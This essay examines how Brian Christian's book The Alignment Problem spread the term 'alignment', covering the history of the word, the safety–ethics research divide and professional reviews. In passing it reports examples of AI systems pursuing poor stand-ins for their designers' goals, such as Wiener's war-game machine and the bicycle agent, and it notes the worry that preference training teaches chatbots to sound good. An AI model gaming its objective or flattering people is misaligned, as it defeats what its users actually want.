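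They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to community, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one community.

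The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject. By their definition, two co-authors cannot work exclusively on opposite subjects, because their joint paper counts for both of them. The collaborations across the divide must therefore include authors with mixed records, whom the calculation assigned to one community or the other. Such authors are common, since 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Co-authors are also likely to get the same label simply because the labels come from the papers they share.

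Another of Roytburg and Miller's headline results is weaker still. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but in the detailed results the 5% are authors. These authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two communities. The share was still 86.4% when they shuffled the researchers' labels at random, so a few well-connected people link this network however its researchers are labelled.

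None of this shows whether the gap has narrowed. Roytburg and Miller have no data from before 2020, and they combine all six years into one network. Christian may have been right that joint papers were becoming more common, but Roytburg and Miller's figures can't confirm it.

Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and found that 10.6% of safety papers from 2020 to 2022 mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% from 2023 to 2025. The earlier figure represents only about 17 papers, so the comparison could miss a small change. Over the whole period, 78% of ethics papers mentioned such harm. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

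Some of the separation comes from Silva's definitions, which put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. To account for this, Silva separately checked the vocabulary of 254 papers about race, regardless of field. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others were about harm caused by safety measures. Developers use filters and extra training to stop language models from producing abuse, and researchers found that these measures can disadvantage Black Americans who write in African American English. Christian had this kind of overlap in mind, but the researchers presented it as an ethics problem.

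## How far did the book spread the term "alignment"?

Researchers had been calling the problem "alignment" for about six years when Christian's book came out, and had already named a forum and a newsletter after it. Christian gave the word a wider meaning and brought it to readers outside AI, but the book's effect on the term's spread is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was released two years later.

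The worry is much older. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought people might use similar machines to decide when to launch a nuclear war. Programmers would have to train such a machine on war games, because real wars would probably wipe out humanity before the machine had enough experience. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

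Wiener's more everyday example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy. He worried most about machines that act too fast for people to step in. Without calling the problem "alignment", he wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure of giving it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

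### From "value alignment" to "AI alignment"

The word is often traced to Stuart Russell. *Value alignment problem*, a research project page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, credits him with the phrase. In the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the contributor "davidad" found it in an essay Russell published in November 2014. But davidad also found a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter on "value alignment". The paper had only 18 citations, and davidad could not tell whether Russell had got the phrase from it.

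The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on existential risk from AI, adopted the word at about the same time. In another online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter from MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested it to the institute in 2014. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October that year and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The institute left out "value" because it thought getting a machine to learn people's values was only part of the problem. Another commenter asked Russell about this at an event, and he said he had not coined the name. Both accounts could be true if Russell passed on a phrase he had picked up elsewhere.

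Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's alignment team, still preferred "AI control" in 2016, but by 2018 he had renamed his blog "AI Alignment". Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, the Alignment Forum opened that July, and Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, six months before Christian's book. Russell had moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the problem of control". davidad therefore concluded that nearly everyone who now talks about AI alignment, including OpenAI and DeepMind, got the word at least partly from MIRI. This is one well-informed person's reconstruction, but its dates are specific and make Christian an unlikely source of the term.

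Research papers followed a similar timetable. In *AI safety* (February 2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic found a sharp rise in research from 2015 and called value alignment the most important long-term topic. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also dates the start of regular publishing on the subject to around 2015.

### Christian's wider meaning

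Not all of these researchers meant the same thing by "alignment" as Christian. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that an aligned system is one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". A robot that buys its owner apples, mistakenly thinking she prefers them to oranges, is still aligned by this definition because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Christian's definition depends on whether the system does what people want, so the robot's mistake would count as a failure of alignment.

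The bicycle rider, the main example from the second part of the book, is an alignment failure under either definition. The pneumonia model, the main example from the first part, is harder to fit into Christiano's definition because it had no aim that conflicted with the doctors' aims. A court's risk score is harder still to fit, since a simple formula isn't trying to do anything.

The person who started the LessWrong discussion understood that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others preferred "AI alignment" because "AI safety" had come to include many kinds of ethical and security concerns. They wanted a separate name for the problem of controlling a very powerful machine. Christian used "alignment" to reunite present-day bias and long-term danger under one term.

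Christian had a precedent in Russell. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) quotes a passage from Russell's 2014 essay saying that people will have to solve the value alignment problem even for "relatively unintelligent AI systems". In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell gave household robots and self-driving cars as a more immediate reason for the research than human extinction. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should work out that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. Christian extended the term from machines that act in people's homes to formulas that only give a judge a number.

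### What other professions took from the book

The book introduced this wide meaning to journals whose readers may never have seen "alignment" used about AI. In June 2024 Declan Grabb, a physician, reviewed *The Alignment Problem* for forensic psychiatrists, who assess defendants and advise courts. He quoted Christian's definition almost in full and highlighted the history of prediction in criminal justice, which goes back to a 1927 attempt in Illinois to predict who would violate parole.

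Grabb then applied the book to his own field. Patients already use AI for their mental health, and he expected future systems to be able to click links and buy things on a person's computer. He asked how such a system would handle a patient who was suicidal or wanted to kill somebody. A model might also recommend that a hospital admit someone against their will, and psychiatrists would have to decide how much of its reasoning they needed to see before acting on the recommendation. Christian's chapters on bias and transparency are sensible preparation for Grabb's questions, but the book does not answer them.

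In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), written for a military-law forum at West Point, the American army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind applies the book to autonomous weapons, a subject it barely touches. He starts from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's remark in the book that machine learning predicts the future only if it looks like the past. Wars rarely look like earlier ones, so data from Ukraine may be no guide to a war in the South China Sea, and may be out of date by the time one begins.

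He also explains why the law of war is hard to turn into a reward. Commanders must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two strikes can look identical from the air and still differ legally, because one commander knows about peace talks or has just received new orders. Even if programmers could put numbers on all this, they would still have to choose whose legal judgement to copy. A weapon that learns by trial and error, as a program can with *Montezuma's Revenge*, may also kill civilians while it learns. Wiener had suggested war games for this reason, though they bring back the problem he raised about games with the wrong rules.

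Christian compares training a neural network to turning knobs. An algorithm makes these adjustments, while people choose the data and the measure of error. Zeskind misreads the comparison to mean that a person judges each error and adjusts the system, so that the person's experience may decide how the weapon behaves. He also judges the technology partly by its state in 2020, five years before he wrote. Neither problem undermines his argument about legal context.

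Other reviewers related the book to religion and economics. In December 2021 a computer-science graduate student recommended it in a journal on science and Christian faith. The student found biased machines terrible but unsurprising, because people are imperfect creators, and thought that researchers could reduce the bias without curing the human nature behind it. In 2024 an economics graduate reviewed the book for a university's labour journal, under a title about the future of jobs, though the review contains little on that subject. The graduate argued that companies may build AI that serves their own profits at the expense of the people who own it, and placed Christian among those who would balance such interests through legislation, whereas a Marxist would get rid of one side.

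These reviews are the most direct evidence that the book spread the term, since each reviewer explains the alignment problem in Christian's sense. They don't show whether psychiatrists or army lawyers then started using the word. Three of the four came out after ChatGPT's release, and Grabb opens by observing that AI had entered society's lexicon "in the last year". Professional journals rarely review a book four or five years after publication, so ChatGPT probably did more to draw these professions' attention to the book than the book had done to spread the term among them.

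### Students and teachers

Christian told Wiblin and Harris he hoped the book would be a "signal flare" for undergraduates and even high-school students deciding what to do with their lives. He had a broad range of careers in mind, such as working on regulation after a degree in computer science and then one in law. He also expected useful ideas from other fields. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, had found that the military and hospitals already knew a great deal about training people to work in teams, and that nobody in robotics was using that knowledge.

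Christian had the impression that data scientists had taken an interest in the book, but there is no other evidence that they had. He roughly estimated that AI research was about ten times the size of AI safety research, and that data science was larger still. If data scientists picked up the term from him, it would have reached far more people than the safety community could reach. He also saw the first generation of AI safety PhD students begin their studies while he was still writing, so some recruitment was under way before the book came out.

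On 3 June 2021 Christian discussed the book at an hour-long event organised by Reboot, a newsletter and event series about technology. The book was meant to cross disciplines, and the three moderators came from sociology, computer science and the National Cancer Institute. Stanford HAI's listing, *Reboot* (2021), describes *The Alignment Problem* as a "history of AI ethics", so the organisers were advertising it under the name of an older and more familiar subject than alignment.

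The careers organisation 80,000 Hours provides a more obvious path from the book into the field. The page for its interview with Christian promotes a "crash course" of ten podcast episodes on transformative AI, and in the interview Wiblin asked him what young listeners could work on. Some of them may have changed their plans as a result, but it's impossible to tell from the interview how many did, and people who listen to a three-hour podcast from a careers organisation are likely to be interested already.

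Teachers can also cover the subject without using the word "alignment". James Miller, who teaches undergraduates about AI risk in an economics course at Smith College, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he much preferred "AI safety" because newcomers find it clearer. Travis LaCroix's textbook on value alignment does use the term. Nyrup says the textbook grew out of a compulsory course for computer-science students, but does not connect the course with Christian. Dated reading lists, or researchers' accounts of choosing the field after reading Christian's book, would be much better evidence of its effect on students than a podcast or a public event.

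### The book or ChatGPT?

One way to test the book's effect would be to count mentions of alignment in newspapers, books and internet searches before and after October 2020, excluding those about car wheels or political alliances. The most useful period would be the 25 months between the book's publication and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If general newspapers had started writing about "the alignment problem" in 2021, the book would be a strong candidate for the cause, but it would be a weak one if they only started in 2023.

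The studies of research papers can't show how far the book spread the term. Juric and colleagues finished theirs before the book came out, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* reviews papers by specialists, who had other places to learn the word. The studies do show that research on alignment began too early for the book to have set it off.

Even a jump in the term's use in 2021 would be hard to attribute to the book, because AI companies were spreading the word at the same time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) picks four papers as highly influential in defining technical alignment, each with more than 1,000 citations. One reports the 2017 backflip experiment, which Christian describes in the book. The other three, published by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, are about training language models to be helpful and harmless or to follow instructions.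 The choice rests partly on the authors' judgement, and a popular book was not eligible for a list of research papers. But the list is good evidence of where engineers get their idea of alignment, which in their work usually means training a chatbot on people's preferences.

Jessica Dai's 2023 essay about the word, *The Artificiality of Alignment* in The Gradient, shows how strong this competition was. Dai, one of the moderators at the 2021 event, certainly knew Christian's book, but the essay takes its definitions from Nick Bostrom and Christiano and most of its examples from ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. By then, a critic of alignment had to deal mainly with what the companies meant by the term.

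The book probably had little effect on what researchers and AI companies call their work, because they were already using the term. It is more likely to have spread the term among general readers in 2021 and 2022, when it was a prominent popular book with "alignment" in its title. After that, millions of people were using chatbots whose makers described them as aligned, which makes any contribution from the book very hard to identify.

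### What people mean by it now

As the word spread, its meaning became less settled. *Large Language Model Alignment* reports that people use "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably and have not agreed on a definition. Some think the vocabulary is a mistake. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, argues in *The problem with the word alignment* that such terms create bias and confusion.

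Others complain about what companies have done with the word. Dai thinks that much alignment work is product development in disguise. Training a chatbot on the answers people prefer makes it more pleasant to use and easier to sell, but may only teach it to sound good. *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's history from inside the alignment community, similarly argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted "alignment research" towards making their systems more capable. Neither complaint is about Christian's meaning, but a reader who learned the word from him could be wrong to assume that a company with an alignment team is working on everything in his book.

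In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2025) responds to this confusion with a new definition, based on what economists call the principal–agent problem. When a client (the principal) hires a lawyer (the agent), the lawyer may have different aims and usually knows more about the case, so the client can't easily check the work. LaCroix treats the person who delegates a task as the principal and the AI system as the agent, so he doesn't have to say what it would mean for a machine to have values.

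LaCroix's definition is about as broad as Christian's, because it covers nearly everything in the first part of Christian's book, from the asthma mistake to the COMPAS dispute, in which courts and defendants want different things from a risk score.

Nyrup agrees with LaCroix about machines that pursue a poor stand-in for someone's goal, but is less convinced by the comparison with lawyers. A lawyer can hide what he knows about his own work from his client, but an AI system may have no such knowledge of itself, so the comparison can make a machine seem more like a person than it is. Nyrup also finds LaCroix's use of "value alignment" too broad. He would keep the term for the problem of poor stand-ins, and treat that problem as one of a larger class that arise when people hand tasks to machines.

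Nyrup admits that this might be a quibble about terminology, but it would change which of the problems in Christian's book count as alignment problems. The bicycle and the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma would still count, but the neural network's opacity would not.
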